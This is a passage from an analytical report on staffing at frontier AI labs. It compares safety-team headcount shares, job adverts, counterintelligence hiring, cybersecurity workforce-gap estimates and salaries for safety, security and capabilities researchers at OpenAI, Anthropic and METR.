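| Anthropic | April 2022 | about 40 | Financial Express |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Later in 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | thezvi |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Later in 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 4,500 | The Indian Express |
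| OpenAI | End of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | The Indian Express |

Anthropic's staff tripled every year on average between April 2022 and September 2026, growing to about 130 times its starting size. A safety team growing by 21% a year would have little more than doubled over the same period. OpenAI's staff more than doubled every year on average between early 2023 and March 2026.

OpenAI's growth plan for 2026 could reduce safety staff's share of its workforce. Glass.ai's figure for OpenAI alone is not public, but the four labs' average of 3.4% would mean 153 safety staff among its 4,500 people in March. If that number grows by 21% while the company grows to 8,000, OpenAI would have 185 safety staff, or 2.3% of the total.

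Safety's share of staff falls by about a third whether it began at 3% or 10%. The new share is the old one multiplied by (1 + s)/(1 + t), where s is the growth of safety staff and t is the growth of total staff. Here that is 1.21/1.78, or 0.68. To keep its share at 3.4%, OpenAI would need 272 safety staff, so it would have to add about 120, net of departures, instead of 32.

The example probably makes OpenAI's safety hiring look slightly better than it is relative to the company's growth, since it assumes a full year of safety growth when the company planned to reach 8,000 employees in about nine months. But OpenAI's safety teams may be growing much faster than the field as a whole, because labs can hire from nonprofits and universities, which would add to their safety staff without adding anyone to the field.

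When companies grow this fast, the safety and total headcounts used to calculate a share should come from the same date. Dividing the 119 people found at Anthropic in March by its 5,300 employees in September gives 2.2%, less than half the share estimated above for March. That calculation leaves out every safety specialist Anthropic hired in between.

### The choice of denominator

Safety staff can become a smaller share of a company's workforce without shrinking relative to capabilities staff, because many new employees work on neither. The Financial Times reported that most of OpenAI's new staff would go into product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI was also recruiting people to help businesses use its tools better. Anthropic planned to triple its workforce outside the United States in 2025 and to make its applied AI team five times as large, according to Business Standard's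 *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that within about a year sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

A hypothetical lab has 2,000 employees, of whom 1,000 do research or engineering on its models, including 150 who work on safety. Safety staff are 7.5% of all employees and 15% of the people who work on models. If the lab then hires 2,000 people in sales and customer support, safety staff fall to 3.75% of all employees but are still 15% of those who work on models.

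The share of total staff can also stay the same while the balance between safety and capabilities shifts. If the same lab later replaces 500 salespeople with 500 capabilities researchers, it still has 4,000 employees, and safety staff are still 3.75% of them, but their share of the people who work on models falls to 10%.

The labs do not publish how many of their employees work on models, so the table below shows three possibilities. It uses a combined staff of 11,000 and compares Glass.ai's count of 373 with the 85 technical safety FTEs in McAleese's list for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The count of 85 is from an earlier date and leaves out xAI, so the figures in the last column are, if anything, slightly too low.

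| Share of staff who work on models | Number of people | Safety share, using 373 | Safety share, using 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,000 | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Half (assumed) | 5,500 | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| A quarter (assumed) | 2,750 | 13.6% | 3.1% |

A critic could therefore say that fewer than 1% of people at these four companies work on safety, and a lab could say nearly 14%, without either inventing a number. Both comparisons are poor. The lower figure (top right of the table) divides a narrow group of researchers by all staff, including the sales force. The higher figure (bottom left) counts security and product safety staff as safety people but leaves similar staff out of the total. A fair comparison would divide safety researchers by all researchers, or everyone who works on safety and security by all staff.

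The right denominator also depends on what the team does. Detecting misuse takes more work as a product gains users, so the number of users may be a better denominator than the number of employees. Company security takes more work as the firm opens offices and hires people who could leak or steal something. In both areas, a safety team that grows more slowly than the business may be falling behind, unless software takes over some of the checking.

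Safety research, by contrast, does not have to grow with a company's total workforce. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users works just as well at a company with 8,000 employees as at one with 4,500. A research team's success depends more on whether it is large enough to tackle the main problems, how good its people are, and how much computing power it gets. The number of capabilities researchers is a more useful comparison than the total workforce, because building more capable models might make alignment harder, while hiring another thousand salespeople does not.

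Small teams can also have a large effect, so headcount is a poor measure of results. Olson's column gave two examples of tech companies winning wide attention for work that employs very few of their people. About a dozen people did most of the work on protein folding that won Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a share of a Nobel Prize, and one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. But a team that depends on one or two people can lose much of its ability when they leave, and a dozen researchers cannot watch over every product.

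Salaries alone are unlikely to explain why a lab's safety team is small. Anthropic had $35 billion of revenue in the year to September 2026, or more than $6.6 million per employee, according to thezvi. If a safety specialist costs $1 million a year, as in the earlier example, hiring another 119 would cost about 0.3% of that revenue. Computing power for their experiments would add to the cost, perhaps by a lot. Even so, a company with this much revenue could afford a much larger safety team if it wanted one and could find the people.

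## Job adverts, hiring records and employer surveys

Job adverts show that a lab wants to hire safety staff, but labs also approach people privately. Hiring records show that people took jobs but omit the posts that stayed empty. Employer surveys collect opinions, often from managers who want more staff but do not set their own budgets.

Adverts, hiring records and surveys can give very different figures for the same lab. Suppose a lab's managers would like 50 more safety researchers, but the budget covers 20. The lab publishes five adverts, each meant to bring in several people, and 12 researchers join within a year. A survey would show that the lab wants 50 researchers, a count of adverts would show five openings, and a hiring record would show 12 hires. The shortage in the narrow sense is the eight posts the lab would pay for but has not filled, and none of the three sources contains that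 figure.

### Open roles at the labs

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, Epoch AI, 2026) categorises the roles that the leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic (31% of open roles) and OpenAI (28%). Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Much of the growth in sales roles came from posts for technical staff who help customers put AI to use. These posts alone made up 17% of OpenAI's total, more than twice the share for research.

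The analysis has no separate category for safety or security. Alignment researchers presumably fall under research, so the 12% and 7% figures cover both them and people who make models more capable. Security engineers and investigators would mostly be counted in other categories. The labs' websites don't help much in separating alignment researchers from those working on capabilities, since Anthropic lists alignment and pretraining jobs under one heading.

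Adverts are also a poor guide to how many people a lab will hire. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a lab might hire one person, ten or none from a single research engineer listing. They counted 21 OpenAI roles related to chip design, or 3% of the company's listings, which implies about 700 listings in total. OpenAI planned to add 3,500 people by the end of the year, so it would have to hire about five people per advert unless it kept posting new ones. About 49 of the 700 listings would be for research and 196 for sales. If OpenAI hired ten people from each research advert and one from each sales advert, it would hire 490 researchers and 196 salespeople, despite advertising about four times as many sales roles.

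If OpenAI's hires match its adverts, researchers will become a smaller share of its staff. Suppose researchers made up a quarter of its 4,500 staff in March and make up 7% of the 3,500 newcomers. The company would gain 245 researchers, but their share of its staff would fall from 25% to 17%.

Safety staff would probably become a smaller share of the workforce too. OpenAI would need about 120 more of them to keep their share at 3.4%, the average Glass.ai found across four labs. If OpenAI hired them all through research adverts, they would fill nearly half of the 245 places. That seems unlikely, although some people in Glass.ai's count, such as engineers who secure products, would be hired through other adverts.

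### Counterintelligence hires

Reuters compiled figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, on how many people AI firms had hired for counterintelligence, one of the smallest specialties. Ma (2026) reported the figures for Fortune in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
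| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Revelio told Reuters that this kind of hiring was new at frontier labs, which had begun to post more explicit counterintelligence roles in the previous couple of years, The Straits Times reported. The totals depend on which jobs Revelio chose to include. Anthropic, for example, was advertising for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers, a job that could count as either counterintelligence or ordinary cybersecurity.

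The increase is less striking when compared with the companies' overall growth. If Anthropic kept hiring at the same rate through December, it would hire about 38 counterintelligence staff in 2026, 2.7 times as many as in 2025. Its whole workforce has tripled each year on average since 2022, so counterintelligence may be no larger a share of its hiring than it was two years ago. The 33 people hired in 2026 equal about 0.6% of the staff it had in September.

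Anthropic has made 56 counterintelligence hires since the start of 2024, nearly half the number of safety staff (119) that Glass.ai found there in March. The 56 includes people who may have since left, while the 119 covers only people in post and may include a few of the same hires. The figures therefore don't establish that the labs now care more about guarding secrets than about safety research. A fair comparison needs a yearly figure for safety hires, which the labs do not publish.

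The Revelio figures fit economic theory, which predicts that companies will spend freely to guard their own secrets. They also fit a simpler explanation, that young companies with almost no investigators had to build their first teams.

Either way, this hiring probably does little to worsen the shortage of safety researchers. A former intelligence officer who joins a lab to look for spies would not otherwise have taken a job in interpretability. The two teams compete for money, but this number of hires costs little for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

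The supply of experienced investigators is hard to increase quickly. The Straits Times reported that ASML was seeking an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years of counterintelligence experience. Anyone who qualifies in 2026 must have started by 2016, long before AI labs offered such jobs. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk management firm, told Reuters that demand exceeded the supply of people with relevant experience. His opinion is informed, but he has a commercial interest because his firm works in the same market.

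### The espionage cases of autumn 2026

News reports linked the hiring to several cases that became public that autumn. In October, for example, OpenAI dismissed the engineer accused of hiding a recording device. According to Ma, the US Justice Department alleged that the engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, an American data analysis company.

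These cases came too late to explain most of the hiring. Reuters published the Revelio figures on the day Huang resigned, so nearly all of the year's recruits must have accepted their jobs before that scandal broke. OpenAI had appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security in August 2025. The cases may lead to more hiring in 2027, but in 2026 they mainly drew attention to teams the companies were already building.

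Constantin summarised a Financial Times investigation into what those teams do. Some of Anthropic's recruits from American intelligence agencies hold "internal risk" posts, in which they monitor the company's own employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and tented areas to close off parts of its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need advance approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

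In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined. A lab that takes these risks seriously has to vet candidates more carefully, which probably lengthens hiring for every sensitive post, including those in safety research.

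### Cybersecurity adverts in the wider market

The labs recruit most of their security engineers from the general cybersecurity market, where two counts of job adverts for 2026 disagree. Cybersecurity postings were 11% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, according to figures from the job site Glassdoor that The Indian Express published in May. But in its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), the staffing firm CyberSN counted 235,786 postings in the United States from January to September, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in the four years it has tracked.

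The two firms' figures conflict even over the same period. September was the only month in which CyberSN counted more postings than a year earlier, so its figures were down in every month of the quarter for which Glassdoor reported a rise. The firms may have drawn on different websites or defined the work differently. CyberSN used listings with duplicates removed and sorted them by the tasks described, because job titles are inconsistent. A count that included duplicates could rise just because employers posted each job on more sites.

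The fall is also less alarming because 2025 was unusually strong. Job postings were down about 4% from 2024, according to Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026). The totals for the three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026). If Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April set off a hiring rush, it was too small or too narrow to raise the American total.

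Postings for AI security engineers rose by 268.3%, to about 2,400 in nine months, but still made up only 1% of all cybersecurity postings. The share of cybersecurity postings that mentioned AI or machine learning anywhere in the text hardly changed, at 14.6% compared with 15.1% a year earlier. Over the same period, postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half. A lab looking for a penetration tester who also understands AI therefore faces less competition for penetration testing skills but much more for AI expertise.

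Adverts for chief information security officers fell from 4,632 to 2,832, even though headhunters were describing a flood of requests for security executives. Both can be true because companies often give their most senior searches to headhunters, and the OECD has noted that adverts cover some occupations poorly because employers do not usually fill them through online platforms. The headhunters quoted in the press also work mainly for large companies, while CyberSN's figures include many small ones. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, suggested to Help Net Security that adverts fell because turnover among other executives had delayed decisions about security posts.

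Few of the jobs are open to beginners. CyberSN classed 9.5% of the American postings as entry level. In Britain, the share of core cybersecurity adverts open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024, according to the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*. The number of core adverts fell by a third in 2024, while the number of cybersecurity graduates grew by about 20% in the latest year for which there are figures. This fits the 2014 forecast by Libicki and colleagues that market forces and government programmes would in time draw more people into the profession. But tight budgets would also reduce the number of adverts, so the British figures do not prove that training solved the shortage.

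### How ISC2 calculated the workforce gap

The most widely quoted estimate of a cybersecurity shortage is far larger than any count of adverts. ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security professionals, put the worldwide gap at 4,763,963 people in 2024, 19.1% more than the year before, as Government Technology reported. ISC2 (2024) described the calculation in a note on its method:

gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current staff) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

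Suppose organisations in a small country employ 1,000 security staff and want 1,200, which is 200 more than they have. If 150 people are about to enter the field and 50 are about to leave it, the net gain of 100 reduces the gap to 100 people.

ISC2 first estimated the US workforce by combining survey answers about team sizes with official figures on the number of businesses of each size, then blending the result with other estimates and with projections from earlier years. It used the US estimate as a baseline for the rest of the world. ISC2 left China and India out of its estimate of the existing workforce because it lacked reliable sources, but included them in the gap. In 2023, about 2.5 million of the 4 million people supposedly missing were in Asia.

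An economist would first object that the formula omits pay. A manager who would like 20 more people if they cost the team nothing may be willing to hire only two at the market wage. An analyst at the trade association CompTIA, quoted in Synack's *Uncertainty hits the cybersecurity jobs market*, said such surveys describe a perfect world in which every executive could hire at will. In 2023, ISC2 added a disclaimer that the gap "does not aim to estimate the actual current job market". Brad (2023) pointed to this disclaimer in a newsletter, *State of the global cybersecurity workforce and the jobs ‘gap’*, and argued that a company that chooses not to advertise a security post has made a business decision about risk.

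The formula can also show a larger shortage when employers cut staff. If the organisations in the example lay off 100 people but would still like 1,200, their current staff falls to 900 and the gap doubles to 200, even though 100 trained people are now looking for work. This may also happen in practice. In 2024, the published gap rose by 19.1%, while 37% of ISC2's respondents reported budget cuts and a quarter reported layoffs in cybersecurity.

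NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), which contractors wrote for the US government's science and engineering statistics agency, found between 14,000 and 55,000 cybersecurity jobs open on commercial job sites, depending on the site and the search terms. It compared these counts with ISC2's US workforce gap of 480,000 and a figure of 570,000 from CyberSeek, a public-private project that collects job adverts. The contractors declined to rely on either of the larger figures because the data and methods behind them are not public.

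| Source | US figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ISC2, 2023 | 480,000 | Extra staff that organisations say they need, after allowing for people entering and leaving |
| CyberSeek, September 2022 to August 2023 | 570,000 | Job openings over twelve months |
| CyberSN, 2023 | 353,368 | Postings over twelve months, with duplicates removed |
| NCSES, 2024 | 14,000 to 55,000 | Postings open at one time |

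Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a year's adverts with the adverts open on one day. The number open at any moment is roughly the yearly total multiplied by the fraction of a year each advert stays up. Brad, who runs a cybersecurity job board, put the average time to fill a post at two to three months. If adverts stay up that long, CyberSN's 353,368 postings would mean about 59,000 to 88,000 open at once, not far above the top of the NCSES range. No similar adjustment reduces ISC2's 480,000, because it counts workers that employers want but may never advertise for.

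The British government defines the gap much more narrowly, as the number by which new entrants fall short of demand each year. Its latest figure is 3,800 people, or 2.7% of a workforce of 143,000. ISC2's American gap was 36% of the workforce it estimated. Security teams in the two countries can't differ that much, so most of the difference must come from the definitions.

Security staff may still be hard to find. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations criticised industry surveys for ambiguous questions and doubtful estimates of the worldwide shortage, but still found signs of a mismatch in some countries. In Australia, for example, cybersecurity salaries grew by 2.7% between 2014 and 2016, compared with average annual growth of 1.7% in the wider IT industry. The difference suggests a mild shortage. Schneier (2023), in *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, also doubted claims of millions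 of vacancies and quoted security writer Ben Rothke, who saw no shortage of generalists or middle managers.

### From missing people to missing skills

ISC2 has since stopped publishing its estimate of the gap, explaining in its latest annual study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), that respondents now thought critical skills mattered more than extra staff. The study surveyed 16,029 people in July and August 2025. The share who said their team had a critical or significant skills need rose from 44% to 59% in a year, while 34% said they had the right number of staff, up from 30%.

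Part of the shortage is a lack of money. When asked why their teams lacked skills, 30% of respondents said they could not find people who had them, 29% said they had no budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the right people but not afford them. Only the first answer describes a shortage that a bigger budget might not solve, and even some respondents who gave it might find people if they offered more. Respondents could choose several causes, so the percentages can't be added.

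AI was the skill that teams most often lacked, named by 41%. This is weaker evidence of demand for AI security specialists than it seems, because respondents who focused on AI skills most often wanted people who could use AI to detect and respond to threats (42%), which is ordinary security work. Fewer (35%) wanted people who could defend AI models from attack.

Surveys from 2026 report similar problems. A SANS Institute study (2026) of almost 1,000 practitioners, managers and personnel staff found that skills gaps had clearly overtaken shortages of people for the first time in its three-year history. In ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026), 56% of European respondents said their teams were understaffed and 55% said they were underfunded. SANS, ISACA and ISC2 all offer training or certification, so they stand to gain from a skills shortage.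 ISC2 is developing a certificate in AI security, yet its chief executive, Scott Beale, conceded in October that hiring needs where AI and security overlap remained uncertain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026).

### What AI safety and security researchers want

These workforce surveys cover people who defend ordinary organisations. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in AI reliability and security which research deserved funding. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents judged how much solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

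Testing models for dangerous capabilities and forecasting new ones came out near the top. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such work, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. Because the question about obstacles was open-ended, the other 26 may have agreed, disagreed or not thought of funding. Respondents may have been arguing for their own budgets, since about half were academics and most of the rest worked in industry or at nonprofits.

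The complaint is about money, and it implies that researchers who could do the testing exist but that the organisations doing it cannot match what other employers offer them. O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills among the field's problems, but this is a premise in their introduction that the survey did not test.

In security engineering, by contrast, four respondents gave access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, an average of 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for the progress that $10 million could buy. Protecting model weights scored 4.50 and 3.25. With so few ratings, one person's answer could shift these averages considerably, but the low scores for progress are easy to understand. If a specialist costs $1 million a year, $10 million pays for a team of five for two years, with nothing left for equipment or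 computing power. Five people might build a useful test of a model's hacking ability in that time, but they could hardly secure a frontier lab's data centres.

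## Pay, and what recruiters report

In 2024 METR, the nonprofit evaluator, advertised for research scientists at $158,000 to $365,000 a year. By August 2026 it was offering research staff up to $503,000. Pay should rise like this when employers compete for too few people. But employers rarely advertise exactly the same job twice, so part of an apparent pay rise may come from a change in the job.

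### METR's researchers

| Date | METR post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| 2024 | Manager of evaluation work | $209,000–$555,000 |
| March 2026 | Research staff | $250,000–$450,000 |
| June 2026 | Research staff, mainly to run evaluations | $285,548–$503,116 |
| August 2026 | Evaluation staff | $286,000–$503,000 |
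| August 2026 | Cyberforensics staff | $402,048–$578,583 |

The size of the rise depends on the starting point. The top of METR's range rose 38% from its 2024 research scientist post, but only 20% from the $420,000 maximum it offered research engineers that year. The rise would be 82% if measured from an undated METR advert that offered up to $276,000 to people who could do either job.

METR's August 2026 post, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, consists mainly of running tests on new models and building the software to do it, so the engineers' 2024 pay range is the closest comparison. The top of the new range was 20% higher and the bottom 59% higher. When the bottom of a range rises faster than the top, the employer is probably either paying more for ordinary recruits or no longer hiring junior ones.

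METR also raised the pay for one post while trying to fill it. In March 2026, it advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at $250,000 to $450,000. By June, METR (2026) listed the post in its own job feed with a range 14% higher at the bottom and 12% higher at the top. In March, METR wanted researchers for two teams and someone to lead a third. By June, it mainly wanted people to run evaluations, who needed less skill in research design, so the change in the work does not obviously justify the higher pay.

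This fits Arrow's account of a shortage, in which employers raise pay in steps because posts stay empty. It could also have been a general pay review. METR's feed listed the same minimum, $285,548, for an infrastructure engineer, which suggests that the organisation uses one pay scale for several jobs and had raised the whole scale.

Other details suggest that METR was finding it hard to recruit. In December 2025 it offered a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate for its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* post, and in 2026 it said it might pay exceptional researchers well above the stated range. But high maximums were not new, since METR had offered a manager up to $555,000 in 2024.

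METR's best-paid post in the table, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, is for someone who can reconstruct a serious break-in across a company's cloud systems and also knows how labs train and deploy models. Its minimum pay is 41% higher than for the evaluation post advertised the same month. That is consistent with the view of LawAI's interviewees that people with top-level skills in both AI and a second field are exceedingly rare.

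### OpenAI's investigators

OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator in early 2024 at $140,000 to $275,000, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business report. In late 2026 it advertised for a senior global security investigator at $230,400 to $500,000, which was 65% higher at the bottom of the range and 82% higher at the top.

But OpenAI was also asking for much more experience. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* reported in 2024 that it wanted at least three years. About a year later, OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* advert required five, and the senior post requires eight. If each extra year of experience is worth 8% more pay, five more years would account for a rise of 47%, leaving increases of only 12% at the bottom and 24% at the top over almost three years. The 8% is an assumption, but any reasonable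 figure would account for a large part of the apparent rise.

OpenAI was already advertising the senior post in July 2025. The post's salary range was the same in December 2026 as in February, although the company had hired 22 counterintelligence staff in the meantime and the press was reporting a scramble for former spies. Pay could still have risen, since the range is wide enough for OpenAI to offer every recruit $100,000 more without changing the advert. Even so, comparing pay for the same job over time gives weaker evidence of a rise for investigators than for METR's researchers.

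Anthropic's pay for similar work falls inside OpenAI's range. Huxiu reports that Anthropic offers $320,000 to $405,000 for an engineer with five years' experience to track state-backed hackers. Dagens PS reported Anthropic's pay for a specialist who searches for listening devices in kronor, and it converts to almost exactly the same amount, so the company may use one pay band for both jobs.

### Safety and capabilities pay at OpenAI

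OpenAI advertises salaries for both safety and capabilities researchers, so their pay can be compared within one company. Its Preparedness team, which works on the most severe risks from AI, drew press attention in 2026 with a post paying up to $445,000. The recruit would prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. By October, OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, up from $295,000 to $445,000 for a post with the same title in June.

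| Date | OpenAI post | Kind of work | Advertised base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | ChatGPT agent research | Capabilities | $295,000–$530,000 |
| January 2026 | Preparedness research | Safety | $310,000–$460,000 |
| April 2026 | Agent post-training research | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
| June 2026 | Self-improvement safety | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| June 2026 | Personal AI research | Capabilities | $380,000–$500,000 |
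| August 2026 | Self-improvement research | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
| August 2026 | Codex research engineering | Capabilities | $380,000–$500,000 |
| October 2026 | Self-improvement safety | Safety | $380,000–$500,000 |

The increase between June and October moved the safety post into a pay band that some capabilities staff already had, so it does not necessarily mean that OpenAI was struggling to find safety researchers. OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 for a capabilities post in June, and the same in August to engineers working on its coding product, Codex. Safety pay had not risen steadily before June either. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) offered $15,000 more at both ends of the range in January than the self-improvement post did in June.

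Safety and capabilities posts also shared the lower band. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) offered the same pay as the safety post did in June. In August, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, a listing for the team trying to develop self-improving AI, still offered that band. Base salaries at OpenAI therefore give no sign that safety researchers accept less than their capabilities colleagues or that safety skills earn a premium. OpenAI does not advertise the size of its share grants, so those could still differ.

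Security pay is more mixed. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) offered up to $405,000 in May, somewhat less than the research posts. A list on the job board Inference Jobs shows OpenAI paying up to $490,000 for an engineer to attack its own agents and up to $385,000 for several ordinary software engineers. The highest figure on the list, $555,000, was for getting models to run on a different make of chip, which is not safety or security work.

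Policy specialists earn less than technical ones. Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 for a manager to set rules on chemical weapons and explosives, according to The Jerusalem Post, while OpenAI offered a researcher on biological and chemical risks up to $455,000.

### Why $250 million is a poor yardstick

Much larger sums dominate the news about AI pay. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), an essay in *Nature*, cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million to one researcher. Compared with the $445,000 that OpenAI offered for safety work, this makes it look as if capabilities researchers earn 562 times as much.

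Most of that ratio comes from comparing unlike things. Meta's offer covered four years, so it was worth $62.5 million a year, which brings the ratio down to 140. The offer also went to one person, who had co-founded a start-up, so it is almost no evidence of what other researchers earn. Suppose a lab has 101 capabilities researchers, of whom 100 receive $1 million a year and one receives $62.5 million. The average is $1.6 million, but the median, the pay of the person in the middle, is still $1 million. If the lab's typical safety researcher receives $800,000, the typical capabilities researcher earns 25% more, while the highest-paid one earns 78 times as much.

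The figures are also hard to compare because Meta's was for a whole package and the $445,000 was only a salary. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Is Paying $445,000 for Researcher Role to Study Self-Improving AI* called that salary "total compensation", but OpenAI adds shares and, for some staff, bonuses. If a researcher on $445,000 also received $2 million of shares spread over four years, the package would be worth $945,000 a year. The shares could end up worth far more or nothing, depending on how the company does.

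Shares matter most in comparisons between labs and nonprofits. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, and the adverts support this, since METR's top salary for evaluation staff is slightly above the $500,000 that OpenAI offers safety researchers. But METR has no shares to offer. With the same invented grant, someone earning $450,000 at METR would get $950,000 a year at a lab.

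For most jobs, then, base salaries are the fairest comparison that public figures allow. In the second half of 2026, they were roughly $290,000 to $500,000 for evaluation staff at METR and $295,000 to $500,000 for both safety and capabilities researchers at OpenAI. Temporary posts pay less. Anthropic's safety fellows receive $3,850 a week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. That would come to about $200,000 over a full year.

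### Recruiters' accounts

Austin Cowan of the executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles told The Indian Express in May that packages of $7 million or $8 million were becoming more common for security executives. Cowan attributed the offers to a recognition that "there's so few people who have the skill set". Kathy Lavinder, who founded the recruitment firm SI Placement, told Reuters that top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on their shares, according to The Straits Times.

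The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Cowan did not say how many years a package covers, but if it is four, as in Meta's offer, $8 million comes to $2 million a year, in the middle of Lavinder's range. Both recruiters were describing the pay of people who run security for a whole company, which does not show what an engineer or investigator earns.

Michael Piacente, a managing partner at the security search firm Hitch Partners, said that requests for highly technical security executives had risen "five-, maybe sevenfold" since the previous autumn. The firm had turned down many searches as a result. This is good evidence that employers are rushing to hire, but weaker evidence that candidates are scarce. A small search firm would have to refuse work after a fivefold increase even if suitable candidates were plentiful, because its staff could not handle so many searches. A company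 that approached three firms about the same vacancy would also add a request to each firm's count.

Recruiters also gain from talk of scarcity, since search firms commonly charge a percentage of the recruit's first-year pay, so a higher offer can mean a higher fee. Cowan and Piacente may still be right, but their accounts need support from someone without the same financial interest.

Lea Kissner, LinkedIn's chief information security officer, described a job market that was getting "hotter and hotter", even though Kissner, as an employer, would benefit from less competition for staff. Mid-level security engineers were asking for higher pay and more interesting work. This is one employer's experience in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the fall in adverts for security chiefs that CyberSN recorded suggests that most employers did not see the same rush.

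### Competing without a higher salary

A lab can hire a whole team by making a deal with its employer. In what Sanders and Schneier call a "reverse-acquihire", a technology company takes a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up. They put the industry's spending on such deals in the billions of dollars. The buyer gets people who already work well together, and the start-up may lose the people its investors were backing.

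Expensive hires may soon leave. In 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Meta lost several researchers it had recruited at great cost for its superintelligence team. Such departures can interrupt projects and leave labs paying again to recruit from the same small group, without adding to the total number of specialists.

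Researchers told Axios that they also cared about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Labs have more computing power than universities and nonprofits. Some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. Others wanted to earn as much as they could before AI systems took over more of their work, which gives them a reason to change jobs now even if they are happy where they are.

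Money can also attract people a lab would rather not hire. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about recruits who came for the pay and not the mission. If a safety team relies on staff accepting less pay for work they believe in, those staff will be harder to keep when their colleagues mostly care about the money.

METR has an advantage that does not depend on pay, because as a nonprofit it can sponsor foreign specialists for H-1B visas without entering the annual lottery that commercial employers face. It also pays candidates for work tests and an in-person trial that usually lasts about two days. These let people without a famous employer on their CV show what they can do, and let METR consider people the labs may have overlooked.

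Labs have also recruited prominent former security officials to boards and advisory councils. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board in June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director. They do not carry out investigations themselves, but they know many people who could. Their presence may also reassure intelligence officers who are wary of joining a technology company.

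A company can also reassign its own staff to security. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure, according to one person interviewed for The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Such a move can strengthen security within weeks without appearing in any count of adverts or hires. It works for tasks that a good software engineer can learn quickly, but less well for counterintelligence, which takes years of experience. Because those engineers already worked at OpenAI, the move also shows that a lab can treat a security shortage partly as a question of priorities.

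### Benefits in ten million job adverts

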